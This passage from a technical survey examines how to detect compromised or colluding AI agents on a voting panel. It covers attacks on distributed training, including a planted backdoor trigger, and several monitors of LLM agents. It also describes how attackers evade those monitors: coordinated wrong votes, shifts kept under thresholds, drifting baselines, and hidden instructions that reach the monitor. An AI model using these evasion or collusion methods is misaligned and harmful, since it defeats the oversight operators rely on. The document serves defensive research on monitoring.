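Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, treated this choice as a game. Their simulated network had 20 sensors, each with an honest error rate ε of 10%, and the aggregator decided four yes-or-no questions together. The attackers chose a flip probability between 50% and 100%, where 50% means reporting at random. The aggregator didn't see the flip probability, so it guessed it and used the best rule for that guess.

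That rule considers every possible set of answers and picks the one that makes the reports most likely. When each sensor is compromised independently with probability π, the likelihood of a set of answers is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{20}\Big[(1-\pi)(1-\varepsilon)^{c_i}\,\varepsilon^{\,4-c_i}+\pi\,(1-\delta)^{c_i}\,\delta^{\,4-c_i}\Big]$$

where *c*ᵢ is the number of sensor *i*'s four reports that match those answers, and δ is the error rate of a compromised sensor. A sensor whose reports all contradict a set of answers doesn't count heavily against it, because the sensor may be a compromised one that reverses everything. The rule therefore reverses suspicious reports automatically and has no need to discard them.

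| Compromised sensors | Best attack with 4 joint decisions | Error, 4 joint decisions | Error, 10 joint decisions | Error, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each with probability 0.3 | Always flip | 3.5% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Exactly 6 | Report at random | 0.038% | 0.012% | 1.7% |
| Exactly 8 | Always flip 82% of the time, otherwise report at random | 0.4% | 0.04% | 12.5% |
| Exactly 9 | Always flip | 5.5% | 0.16% | 27.9% |

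The first two rows have the same average number of compromised sensors, yet the error differs by a factor of about 90. In the first row, the number varies. By the binomial formula, more than half the sensors are compromised 1.7% of the time, and exactly half are compromised 3.1% of the time. When attackers that always flip are in the majority, the aggregator treats them as the honest sensors and gets nearly everything wrong. When they make up half, it has to guess. Those two cases give an error of 1.7% + 3.1%/2, or 3.3%, nearly all of the 3.5%. Always flipping is the best attack because it does the most damage when at least half the sensors are compromised.

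When exactly six of the 20 sensors are compromised and the aggregator is given that number, there are no such occasions. Sensors that always flip form a visible minority, and the aggregator reverses their reports. If it assumes constant flipping, its error is only 0.0005%. Random reports don't provide that information, so the aggregator has to rely on the 14 honest sensors. Those alone would be wrong about 0.01% of the time, close to the 0.012% in the simulation with ten joint decisions. The advantage of reporting at random was small when the aggregator accounted for it. Against that aggregator, random reports caused 76 errors in 200,000 simulated decisions and flipping 80% of the time caused 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

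Attackers who always lie are easier to identify when the aggregator judges more decisions together, which gives attackers a reason to report at random instead. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) examined a case with 45% of sensors compromised and honest sensors wrong 15% of the time. Always flipping the report was the best attack until the aggregator judged about 10 independent decisions together, or 13 when successive answers tended to be the same. Beyond that, random reporting did more harm.

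Reputation schemes give attackers a different incentive. Kallas tested the reputation score described earlier on 100 simulated sensors, 46 of them compromised, with an honest error rate of 20%. Always flipping remained the best attack. It produced an error rate of 19.8% when the score only counted agreements with the aggregator's provisional decisions, and 13.8% when the score also reflected how strongly the other reports supported each sensor's own. Without removals, the error rate was 27.5%.

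Lying less would have improved the attackers' reputations in these simulations, but it would have greatly reduced their influence overall. When they flipped 90% of their reports instead of all of them, the error rate under the simpler score fell from 19.8% to 6.6%, and at 60% it was 0.15%. With 46 liars among 100 sensors, the provisional decisions are often wrong, so attackers who always lie still have a good chance of keeping their reputations. A reputation scheme also discards a suspect's reports without using the information in them, so an attacker loses nothing by being consistently wrong.

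On a software panel, ignoring a suspect's votes is safer than reversing them, despite the optimal rule's much lower error rates. The operator will rarely know how many agents are compromised, and an attacker that realised its votes were being reversed could start voting honestly. The aggregator would then turn the attacker's correct votes into wrong ones, and the panel's error rate would return to 4.7%.

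The attackers in these games also flip their reports blindly, with the same probability on every question. The 2015 and 2017 papers both propose future work on attackers that see more of the data and flip a report only when doing so might change the decision. Agent 7, which lies only on ties, is the extreme case of such an attacker.

### Small shifts in distributed training

Engineers who train AI models on many computers at once have already had to detect attackers who imitate honest participants. In each round, each computer, called a worker, trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data and sends the resulting parameters (the numbers that define the model) to a server, which combines them. A compromised worker can send anything. Early defences discarded outliers, on the assumption that harmful contributions would be far from the honest ones.

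*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers could stay within the normal spread of honest workers' values. The compromised workers all shift each parameter in the same direction by *z* standard deviations, with *z* chosen so that a few honest workers probably lie even further out. The shifted value then looks like the middle of the group. If 24 of 50 workers are compromised, they need two honest workers beyond them to control the median. The paper treats this as two out of 50, or 4%, and uses the normal curve to calculate that *z* can be as large as 1.75. But those two must come from the 26 honest workers, so a *z* of about 1.4 would be a better estimate. The attackers don't need to see the honest workers' data, because they can use their own workers' results to estimate how much honest ones vary.

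In one experiment, about 20% of 51 workers attacked the training of a small image classifier by shifting every parameter by one standard deviation. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and plain averaging lost 28% of that accuracy. The three defences lost more, from 45% for Trimmed Mean, which averages the values nearest the median, to 66% for Krum, which keeps only the contribution closest to its neighbours. Honest contributions vary randomly across about a million parameters, so a malicious contribution that shifts each parameter slightly often looks more typical than any honest one. Plain averaging lost less accuracy because the honest contributions diluted the shift.

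A smaller shift was enough to plant a back door. With 24% of workers compromised, the attackers made a model that reads handwritten digits answer "0" when an image had a bright square in the corner. Under all three defences, the back door worked on at least 99.9% of images with the square, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

These defences judged each round separately. In 2020, two groups proposed also using workers' behaviour in earlier rounds. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, the server adds up each worker's contributions over many rounds and permanently excludes any worker whose total is too far from a typical one. As with extra wrong votes over a long record, the total from a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, while honest deviations partly cancel, so their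 total grows only with √*T*.

With 4 of 10 workers using the 2019 attack, earlier defences reached only 21% to 33% accuracy on a standard image test. The defence with memory reached about 92%, as good as training with honest workers alone. Allen-Zhu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own method, weak enough to stay under its threshold. The server caught none of the attackers, but staying undetected limited the damage they could do, and accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.3%. The same attack did more damage on a harder test with 100 categories instead of 10, where accuracy was about 60%, compared with 68% under attacks that the server caught.

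Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attackers can coordinate small attacks over time and defeat rules that limit only the harm in each round. As a defence, they had workers average their own contributions over time and had the server clip any that were still too large. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) then presented an attack on this clipping defence.

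*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses the 2019 attack as a standard test and tunes its strength for maximum effect. The attack still weakens Krum in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026). That paper proposes a defence that withstands the attack but claims no protection against attackers that adapt fully. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), the server clips large contributions, so the attacker scales its own to exactly the maximum allowed size. A lower maximum would stop the attacker but make the model much less accurate.

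*Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence with memory on five simulated cameras learning to recognise fires. One compromised camera sent a weakened version of its honest contribution. When the camera removed 80% of the contribution, the system expelled it after about 10 rounds, and when the camera removed 30%, after about 28. At 20% or less, the system never expelled it, but the model's accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of normal.

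This fits the idea that an undetectable attack is also harmless, but the test was easy. Krum never expelled the camera and kept using its contributions in about a third of the rounds when the camera removed 40% to 50%. Even then, accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than without an attack. The test also had only one attacker, which never changed its strategy.

### Coordinated mistakes on the panel

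The same kind of coordination works on a voting panel. Suppose three of the nine agents are compromised, know the right answers, and each vote wrongly on exactly 20% of changes, but always on the same ones. Sealed votes don't prevent this, because the agents can follow a rule they agreed on earlier, such as approving any change that contains a certain phrase. The panel is wrong on 34.5% of the changes they choose. Overall, it is wrong 7.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for nine honest agents, although each compromised agent's record of right and wrong votes has the same distribution as an honest agent's.

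Comparing pairs of agents exposes this version quickly, even if the operator doesn't know the right answers. The three agents agree with one another on every change, while two honest, independent agents agree on 68% of changes. An honest pair would agree 22 times in a row only about once in 4,800 attempts, rare enough to keep the false alarm rate at 1% across all 36 pairs.

Attackers can make themselves harder to find by coordinating less often. If they vote wrongly together on only one change in 20 and make their other mistakes independently, they agree with each other on 75% of changes, compared with 68% for honest pairs. Detecting that difference in a single pair would take about 600 votes, even if the operator knew the honest rate exactly. The panel would still be wrong 34.5% of the time on the changes the attackers chose. Shared mistakes among honest models would make colluding agents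 even harder to detect.

### Which imitation costs the attacker influence

| What the attackers have to match | What they can still do | Panel wrong overall | Panel wrong on chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's error rate, votes visible | Vote wrongly on every tie | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| One agent's error rate, votes sealed | Choose which changes to get wrong | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Three agents' separate error rates, votes sealed | Make their mistakes together | 7.0% | 34.5% |
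| The full pattern of votes and right answers | Choose which changes to get wrong | 2.0% | Up to 5.6% for one agent |

The table assumes that all changes are equally hard. An attacker can match honest voters' error rate and lose little influence if it can see the other votes, recognise hard changes or coordinate with accomplices, because it can save its wrong votes for when they matter. If it also matches the pattern of ties and agreements, it can no longer affect the panel's average error rate.

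An attacker that imitates honest voters can still choose which changes to vote wrongly on, because a record of votes and answers doesn't show what each change was worth to the attacker. The operator can partly address this by scoring the most dangerous changes separately, such as those that touch customer records. To look honest on that score, an attacker has to vote correctly on 80% of them. But if only one change in ten is that sensitive, collecting the same number of votes takes ten times as long, and an attacker that needs only one back door may get it approved before the operator has enough evidence.

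## Checking messages and internal activity as well as votes

One wrong approval doesn't show that an agent is compromised, because honest agents also wrongly approve a fifth of bad changes. The agent's written reason is more informative. To approve a change that exposes customer records, a compromised agent has to invent an argument that the change is safe or leave out the fault, and a careful reader may notice either the first time it happens.

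Like a vote-only test, a detector that also checks messages can't catch an attacker whose votes and messages together follow the same pattern as an honest agent's. But a convincing false argument is harder to produce than a convincing vote. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, the detector can also use the model's internal activity, which most attackers can't control directly.

### Reading messages and questioning suspects

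In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that do harm while appearing to cooperate. They put one such agent into a group running GPT-4o-mini and gave it one of four strategies: push a plausible but inferior answer, shift the discussion to a slightly different question, present an invented fact as common knowledge, or waste time on needless detail. In groups that discussed as equals, shifting the question cut the share of programming tasks solved from 84% to 51%. Wasting time barely affected accuracy on most tasks, but the groups used 45% to 68% more text.

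Their detector, AgentXposed, needs only what an outside user can see, which is each agent's public role and what it writes and does.

1. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, one of which is honesty, using its role and early messages.
2. It updates the scores as the discussion continues. If an agent's scores have moved by more than one point on average, the questioning starts.
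3. It asks questions tailored to the agent's earlier replies, loosely following a police interrogation method, and rescores the agent after each answer. The detector flags agents whose scores move furthest.

Xie and colleagues tested this on logs of groups answering multiple-choice questions. The detector caught between 56% and 78% of the attackers, depending on the strategy and how the group was organised, and 75% to 84% of its flags were right. Agents that pushed inferior answers were the easiest of these to catch and time-wasters the hardest. The detector identified up to 95% of cruder attackers, such as one that confidently stated made-up facts.

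The paper gives no false alarm rate. Its percentages are consistent with 80 attackers per test, and in the best test the detector caught 62 attackers and wrongly flagged 12 honest agents. With the same honest agents but only 8 attackers, it would catch about six and still wrongly flag 12, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

Questioning can also create the inconsistency it is meant to reveal. Shu's judges often changed their verdicts after a second look alone. An operator who questions suspects should also put the same kind of questions to clean copies of the model and measure how far their scores move.

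### Credit scores learned from simulated debates

A detector can also learn from examples to recognize misleading messages. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) trained a small model to give each message a credit score based on the question, a summary of the discussion so far and the message itself.

1. They simulated debates with planted attackers and collected more than 100,000 training pairs. Each pair has a good response to a question and a wrong or misleading one.
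2. They trained the model to score the good response higher. If the two scores are *R*₊ and *R*₋, training reduces

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_+ - R_-)}}$$

which is close to zero when the good response scores much higher and large when it scores lower. A second term of the same form compares the good response with a reference answer.

3. In a live debate, each protected agent scores the others' messages in every round. It stops listening to the *k* lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate.

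The detector needs only the messages once it is running, but training it requires questions with known answers.

Each test group had five honest agents and three attackers. The attackers used six kinds of attack, three of which were absent from the training data. By the third round, the groups answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly under the weaker attacks and 83% to 88% under the stronger ones, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. According to the paper's abstract, detection is close to 100% within two rounds, but in the detailed results the method missed 9% to 14% of attackers and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents.

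Those false alarm rates don't apply to a panel without an attacker, because the rule always drops *k* agents. If nine honest agents use it with *k* = 1, each ignores another honest agent from the first round onwards. Dropping only agents whose score falls below a fixed threshold would avoid this, but the operator would have to find a threshold that works for both easy and hard changes.

The training pairs also teach the model to recognise wrong answers, whatever their cause. That works as long as the grader can identify the right answer. Here the grader had 3 billion parameters and the honest debaters had 72 billion, so if a change is hard enough to split the panel, the grader may well be unable to identify the right answer either. It could easily give the lowest score to the only agent that noticed the gateway protecting the customer records.

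### Tracing each agent's contribution to the answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for judging an agent by how other agents respond to it. The method needs the full transcript, including who read whose messages, but no training and no access to the models.

1. A language model outside the group compares each message with what its reader wrote next. The link scores +1 if the reader agreed with the message or built on it, −1 if the reader contradicted it, and 0 if it made little difference.
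2. In the last round, each agent scores +1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The method then works backwards. If *g*ᵢⱼ is the score of the link from agent *i* to reader *j*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of readers, agent *i*'s score in round *t* is

$$S_i(t) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\, S_j(t+1)$$

4. It averages each agent's scores over all the rounds and measures how far that average is from each other agent's. If the mean distance is at least 1.5, the method flags the agent and deletes its messages.

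Suppose the nine agents discuss a change for two rounds. Agent 7 argues for approval, the other eight contradict it, and the panel rejects the change 8–1. In the last round, agent 7 scores −1 and the others score +1. In the first round, agent 7 scores −1 again because the eight readers who contradicted it each score +1. Seven readers agree with an honest agent's first message, which gives +1 each. Agent 7 contradicts that message, but because agent 7 itself scores −1, this also gives +1. Agent 7 therefore averages −1, and everyone else averages +1. Agent 7's mean distance is 2, the highest possible, and the method flags it.

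It would flag an honest agent that had found the gateway and held its ground in exactly the same way.

A lone attacker can escape detection if either side gives way early enough. Suppose a debate lasts *T* rounds, every agent reads every other, the link scores contain no mistakes, and the disagreement ends after *c* rounds. The lone agent's mean distance is then 2*c*/*T*, whether it gave in or won everyone else over. For that mean to reach 1.5, the disagreement has to last at least three quarters of the debate. An attacker that persuades the whole panel halfway through scores 1 and escapes, as does one that sees it is losing and concedes at that point.

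The same arithmetic applies to colluding groups. If *m* of the nine agents support each other and hold out to the end against the rest, each has a mean distance of 2(9 − *m*)/8, which is 1.75 for two colluders, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for four. The method therefore catches groups of up to three but misses groups of four. It would also flag an honest minority of up to three that held out in the same way. If discussion never changed anyone's vote, the method would flag at least one agent in 78% of an honest panel's decisions. Most dissenters do change their votes during discussion, so the real figure would be much lower, but the agents flagged would be those that were not persuaded, including any that were right.

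Wu and colleagues tested groups of five GPT-4o agents, some discussing as equals and others with two extra agents reviewing their answers. In the groups of equals, an attack cut the share of correct answers from 88.4% to 76.3%, and the method restored it to 85.4%. With reviewers, the figures were 88.7%, 78.6% and 87.5%. Detection accuracy was 91% for equals and 93% with reviewers, and the method added about 10% to the running time. It was especially accurate against attackers that copied another agent's message with small changes in meaning, at 94% to 95%, compared with 81% to 83% for G-Safeguard, an earlier detector trained on patterns of communication between agents.

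The attacked groups still answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly, so the attacker lost most debates, and this method works best when the attacker loses. A separate detection rate for the debates that the attacker won would be more informative. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 cut detection to 47%. Lowering it to 1.3 raised detection to 96% but removed so many useful messages that the groups gave more wrong answers.

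### Measuring activity inside the model

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare these with the activations from normal runs and don't use the wording of the messages.

1. The operator collects runs known to be clean and records the last layer's activations at the end of each response.
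2. It scales each list to length one and averages them. The result, μ, stands for normal activity.
3. For each new response with activations *h*, the detector computes a distance based on the angle between *h* and μ:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot \mu$$

4. It flags the agent if δ is above a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments.

Checking internal activity requires a model whose internal numbers the operator can read, which rules out models available only as an online service. A panel that mixes models needs a separate average for each one. The method needs only about 50 clean runs, and checking a response adds roughly 0.2% to the time needed to write it.

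The attacks in the tests were hidden instructions worded like ordinary requests, false tool results, and false entries in an agent's memory. With up to 40% of agents compromised, the detector caught 92% to 95% of them and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones. When the agents worked in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of honest agents on the same attacks. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a panel, because with nine honest agents and independent false alarms, at least one honest agent would be flagged on 37% of decisions.

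All three attacks put harmful text into what the agent reads, and the activations at the end of a response partly summarise that text. The detector may therefore be detecting tampered input more than bad intentions. That makes it a promising defence against an instruction hidden in a code comment. It is less likely to help if training gave the model harmful goals, because the clean runs come from the same model and μ would include the effect of those goals on its activations.

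An attacker could shift μ gradually, as with any moving baseline. In groups that work in rounds, the detector updates μ after every round, keeping 70% of the old average and taking 30% from agents it has just judged normal. After ten rounds, the original clean runs make up less than 3% of μ. Turning off the updates lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87. This score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flags that are correct. Xu and colleagues list slow attacks as an open problem, though they argue that avoiding detection at every step would be difficult.

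### A monitor faces a trained persuader

The attackers in these four studies followed written instructions or relied on planted text. Ju and colleagues show that a monitor can perform differently against an attacker trained to persuade.

Three honest agents and one attacker debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and then only the honest agents voted. All the honest agents ran Qwen3.5-9B, and a prompt made one of them especially suggestible. The attacker argued for a wrong answer picked at random. Each kind of attacker took part in 1,200 debates on 400 questions.

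The monitor was another copy of Qwen3.5-9B. Its input included the question and the full transcript of each finished debate, but not the right answer or whether there had been an attack. Its prompt included a note that honest agents can be wrong and can change their minds. The monitor had to name one agent as the attacker or answer that all four were honest.

| Attacker | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor names the attacker | Attack succeeds and monitor misses it |
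|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Earlier attack that the monitor missed most often | 57.8% | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| Earlier attack that did most damage | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| New trained attacker | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

The most damaging of the earlier attacks was also one of the easiest to detect. The new attacker did far more damage and the monitor caught it far less often, even though the attacker's training did not reward it for avoiding a monitor.

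The monitor also flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates without an attacker, or about 5% for each of the four agents. It therefore flagged the trained attacker only two and a half times as often as it flagged a typical innocent agent. If one debate in ten contained this attacker, fewer than 7% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

Accusations, like wrong votes, can be added up over many debates. By the sample-size formula for votes, catching this attacker with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power would take roughly 150 debates, of which the attacker would win about 100.

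A more capable monitor would probably do better, because this one ran the same small model as the agents the attacker was fooling and had to answer with a single digit without reasoning first. In one debate, the attacker asserted that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12, and an honest agent that had answered 10 changed its answer. A monitor that could run a line of code would have caught the error. On a software panel, the operator could have agents support their claims with something a program can check, such as a failing test or the line of code that checks permissions.

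### Making honest agents harder to persuade

Ju and colleagues also tried four ways to protect the honest agents directly. Three hide some messages from each agent, and the fourth retrains the agents.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Hide the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Hide the message a language model rates lowest, if it rates below the reader's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
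| Hide agents that are less confident than the reader | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Train honest agents on attacked debates | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The most effective of the three filters hides lone dissenters, so it would also silence an honest agent that had found something the others missed.

To retrain the honest model, the researchers took moments in attacked debates and had it write several replies to each. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched the one the same agent had given at that point in a debate without an attack, and "swayed" otherwise. They then trained the model on about 5,700 pairs to prefer consistent replies. The labels don't depend on the correct answer, so the method could work on real software changes where nobody knows the correct answer yet.

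This removed nearly all of the damage. It also raised accuracy under the strongest earlier attack, which the training had not included, from 42.8% to 68.1%. Agents trained to keep their answers might also ignore a colleague who is right, as stubborn agents do. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, which is some evidence against this, but the experiment did not separately measure how often one correct agent could still convince the others. It also did not let the attacker retrain against the new agents.

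Retraining is most useful when a panel has to discuss before it decides, because an operator who doesn't need discussion can already keep this attacker's arguments from affecting the result by counting sealed first votes.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

A published detection rate applies to the attacks, models and questions in the experiment that produced it. An operator should test a detector on the real panel before relying on it there.

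1. **Set the threshold first.** Choose it on one set of questions, then run every test below on different ones.
2. **Run it on a clean panel.** Record how often it flags each agent and how often it flags anyone at all, since a person has to deal with every flag.
3. **Stage correct dissents.** Give one honest agent a fact that the others lack, such as the settings file for the gateway, and count how often the detector flags that agent for being right. If it flags none in 60 such cases, the true rate is probably below 5%.
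4. **Try known attacks.** Include some that differ from those used to build the detector. Benchmarks such as *TAMAS*, which Ju and colleagues cite as a test of adversarial members in groups of agents, are one place to find them.
5. **Let the attacker study the detector.** Give it the method, the threshold and its own current scores, and let it revise its approach over many attempts. Report its best result, and run the same attack with the detector off.
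6. **Compare the panel's error rates.** Measure them with and without an attack, and with and without the detector.
7. **Count the decisions lost before detection.** A detector that eventually catches every attacker may still be too slow.

The clean runs in the sixth step matter because a defence can do harm when nobody is attacking. Ju and colleagues also tested groups that had to agree on a number. With no attacker present, the filter that uses a language model to rate messages cut these groups' rate of agreement from 46% to 25%.

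The four error rates also show how common attacks have to be before a detector is worth using. If it adds *c* percentage points of errors on clean decisions and removes *g* points on attacked ones, it reduces errors overall when the share of decisions under attack is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

In one set of results from Wu and colleagues, the detector lowered accuracy from 90% to 89% without an attack and raised it from 79% to 88% under their standard attack. At those rates, the detector would improve overall accuracy only if more than one decision in ten were attacked. The one-point loss may be chance, since the groups with reviewers did slightly better with the detector even when nobody attacked, so the operator should measure it on many decisions without an attack.

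For the seventh step, suppose an attacker wins unnoticed in a share *s* of debates and the monitor names it in a share *d*, independently each time. On average, the attacker wins *s*/*d* debates before the monitor first names it. This average is 0.685/0.130, or 5.3, for the trained persuader and 0.35 for the most damaging earlier attack. The operator will lose more debates if it waits for several accusations before acting.

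Few researchers have tried the fifth step. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of it. In the first, compromised agents could falsify the link scores, turning contradiction into agreement and vice versa. The groups of equals then answered 84% of questions correctly, down from 86% with genuine scores, and the groups with reviewers answered 85% correctly, down from 87%. This kind of test is worth copying because any detector that relies on a language model gives the attacker something else to manipulate. For example, an instruction hidden in a software change can reach the monitor as well as the panel.

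In the second version, the attackers knew who talked to whom, how the scoring worked and the current scores around them. They could alternate right and wrong answers or disguise their opposition. Detection accuracy fell from above 90% to 81% in groups of equals and 82% in groups with reviewers. The lowest accuracy was 67%, on chemistry questions in groups with reviewers. The groups still answered 83% and 85% of questions correctly.

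The results are good, but it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy was due to the detector. The paper reports no run of the second attack with the detector off, and an attacker that sometimes answers correctly does less harm even without a detector. The attackers followed instructions and did not learn from repeated failures. The detector also flagged some honest agents that the attacker had misled. Wu and colleagues count this as a benefit because removing those agents stops the error from spreading, but an operator should record it as a false accusation.

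| Detector | What it needs | Attackers caught | False alarms | Tested against attackers that know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning suspects (Xie and colleagues) | Messages and replies to questions | 56–78% | 16–25% of flags wrong | No |
| Credit scores (Feng and Pan) | Messages, and labelled debates for training | 86–91% | 8–13% of honest agents | No, only discussed |
| Contribution scores (Wu and colleagues) | Messages and who read them | 91–93% detection accuracy | No separate figure in the main results | Yes, with instructed attackers: 81–82% |
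| Activations (Xu and colleagues) | The model's internal numbers and clean runs | 92–95% | 4–7% of honest agents | No, left to future work |
| Transcript monitor (Ju and colleagues) | Messages | 13% of trained attackers | Someone accused in 20.5% of clean debates | No |

The rows come from different attacks and questions, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. None of the five has passed the whole procedure. The contribution scores have passed the hardest test so far, while the other four have been tested only against attackers that didn't try to adapt to them. The retrained honest agents have also been tested only against such attackers, although they resisted one attack that was new to them.

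For the software panel, a sensible first step is to run a transcript monitor and the vote statistics on the same past decisions and see how often both flag the same honest agent. If they often do so for the same reason, such as a lone dissent, a second flag adds little evidence to the first.

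## Deciding what to do about a flagged agent

Every detector sometimes flags honest agents, so the response to a flag has to make sense whether or not the flag is right. The operator can audit the decisions the agent influenced, lower the weight of its vote, exclude it, or bring in a person.

### What exclusion costs

Excluding one of nine agents leaves eight, and eight honest agents tie 4–4 on 4.6% of changes. The table shows how often the remaining panel is wrong, assuming compromised agents always vote for the wrong answer.

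| Response | Flagged agent is compromised | Flagged agent is honest, panel is clean | Flagged agent is honest, another is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 5.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Exclude it, toss a coin on ties | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Exclude it, let a person decide ties | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Replace it with a clean agent | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

If coin tosses break ties, excluding a compromised agent removes 2.3 percentage points of error, and excluding an honest one from a clean panel adds 1.4. Exclusion therefore reduces expected error only if the flag has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A vote is worth counting if it is right more than half the time. An agent with probability *q* of being compromised is right 80% × (1 − *q*) of the time, which falls to 50% at *q* = 37.5%.

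In the earlier example, 1% of agents were compromised and 48% of flags were correct, so excluding every flagged agent lowers the average error rate from 3.7% to 3.3%. If only 0.1% of agents are compromised, 8% of flags are correct, and excluding every flagged agent raises the average error rate from 2.3% to 3.3%.

Removing a correctly flagged agent can also make the panel less accurate. An agent that reverses a quarter of its votes at random is still right 65% of the time, and removing it raises the panel's error rate from 2.6% of changes to 3.3%. But a poisoned agent may save its wrong votes for the changes that matter most, so the operator should replace it rather than keep it. The replacement should run a different model, because another copy of the same one would carry the same trojan.

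Until a replacement is ready, the best response is to stop counting the flagged agent's vote and send ties to a person. If that person always judges correctly and the other eight agents are honest, the panel is wrong on 1.0% of changes, whether or not the flag was right. The person has to review only about one change in 22.

Lowering the weight of a single flagged agent has no effect on this panel unless the weight drops to zero. The other eight votes always produce an even margin, so the ninth vote matters only when they tie, and then any weight above zero, even a hundredth of a vote, decides the result. With two flagged agents, lowering both weights helps only once each falls below one half. If both agents always vote wrongly, the panel is wrong 14.8% of the time at any weight between one half and one, and 3.3% of the time at any weight below one half, because the two together can no longer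 overturn a 4–3 majority.

### Auditing past decisions and finding the cause

An agent has probably been voting for some time when the detector flags it. If the panel counted sealed votes, the agent's own vote changed the result only when the panel split 5–4 and the agent was on the winning side. This happens in about 46 of every 1,000 decisions, few enough for an auditor to recheck them all. If the agent always voted wrongly, all 46 are wrong, and if it was honest, about nine are. On a panel that discusses before it votes, the auditor should also recheck any decision that the discussion reversed.

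The next step is to find out why the agent deviated. If a hidden instruction in one software change misled it, the agent may be fine on every other change, and the urgent task is to remove the instruction and have the panel vote again. A trojan calls for excluding every agent that runs the affected model, including those the detector hasn't flagged. For example, suppose three agents run that model and the detector has flagged only one. The panel is wrong 34.5% of the time with all three voting, 22.2% after the operator excludes the flagged one, and 5.8% after the operator excludes all three (with ties broken by coin toss).

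A person should confirm any permanent exclusion, because an attacker that persuades the rest of the panel can get honest agents flagged. If an automatic rule then excludes four honest agents, the attacker is one of the five that remain, and the panel is wrong 18.1% of the time instead of 5.6%.

### When weights follow past outcomes

Some systems continually adjust every agent's weight. If the weights depend on how often an agent agreed with past decisions, attackers that win early votes gain weight, which helps them win later ones.

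Suppose four of the nine agents are compromised and agree with the panel's decisions 67.2% of the time, while the five honest agents agree 52.8% of the time. If the operator sets each agent's weight equal to its agreement rate, the attackers have a combined weight of 2.69 and the honest agents 2.64. The attackers now win every vote, up from two thirds before the update.

With three compromised agents, the same update usually helps. Their agreement rate is 34.5%, compared with 72.4% for honest agents, and the new weights cut the panel's error rate from 34.5% to 9.9%. But the update can increase the error rate if the operator sets the weights after only a few decisions. About one time in 20, the compromised agents win at least four of the first five decisions. If they win exactly four, their agreement rate is 80%, while honest agents average about 49%, and the resulting weights make the panel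 wrong 74% of the time.

The operator should base each agent's voting weight on verified answers, which attackers can't change by winning votes. The operator should also wait for a reasonable number of these answers before adjusting weights, and cap the weight any agent can reach, since an attacker can earn a good record on changes it doesn't care about.

### Penalties and when they deter

If outside companies supply the agents, the operator can require a deposit and keep it when the detector flags an agent. Huang and colleagues built such a scheme for their path-finding agents. Each agent stakes a deposit *s* every round and gets it back with a reward *b* unless the detector flags it.

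Let *p*_H be the probability that the detector flags an agent for behaving honestly, *p*_D the probability that it flags the agent for deviating, and *u* what the deviation is worth to whoever controls the agent. Honesty earns (1 − *p*_H)*b* − *p*_H*s* on average. Deviating earns (1 − *p*_D)*b* − *p*_D*s* + *u*. Honesty is the better choice when

$$(p_D - p_H)(b + s) > u$$

The left side is the extra chance of getting caught, multiplied by what a caught agent loses. On the software panel, a threshold of 17 wrong votes out of 50 flags 1.4% of honest agents and 61% of agents that reverse a quarter of their votes. If the reward is a tenth of the deposit *s*, the left side is 0.66*s*, so the deposit has to be at least one and a half times what the attacker stands to gain over those 50 votes. For a back door into customer records, the required deposit could be very large.

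No deposit is large enough to deter an attacker that imitates honest votes, because *p*_D then equals *p*_H and the left side is zero. Penalties can also fall on the wrong party. If a supplier's agent obeyed a hidden instruction, the supplier loses its deposit, while the person who planted the instruction loses nothing. The scheme by Huang and colleagues assumes that attackers want to disrupt the group and don't care about tokens, so the experiments don't test deterrence.

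Repeated fines can still remove an attacker that ignores them. With a reward of a tenth of the deposit, an agent that the detector flags half the time loses an average of 0.45 deposits per round. If it starts with ten deposits and can't add more, it runs out of money to stake within about 22 rounds on average. An honest agent at least breaks even on average if the detector flags it in no more than one round in 11.

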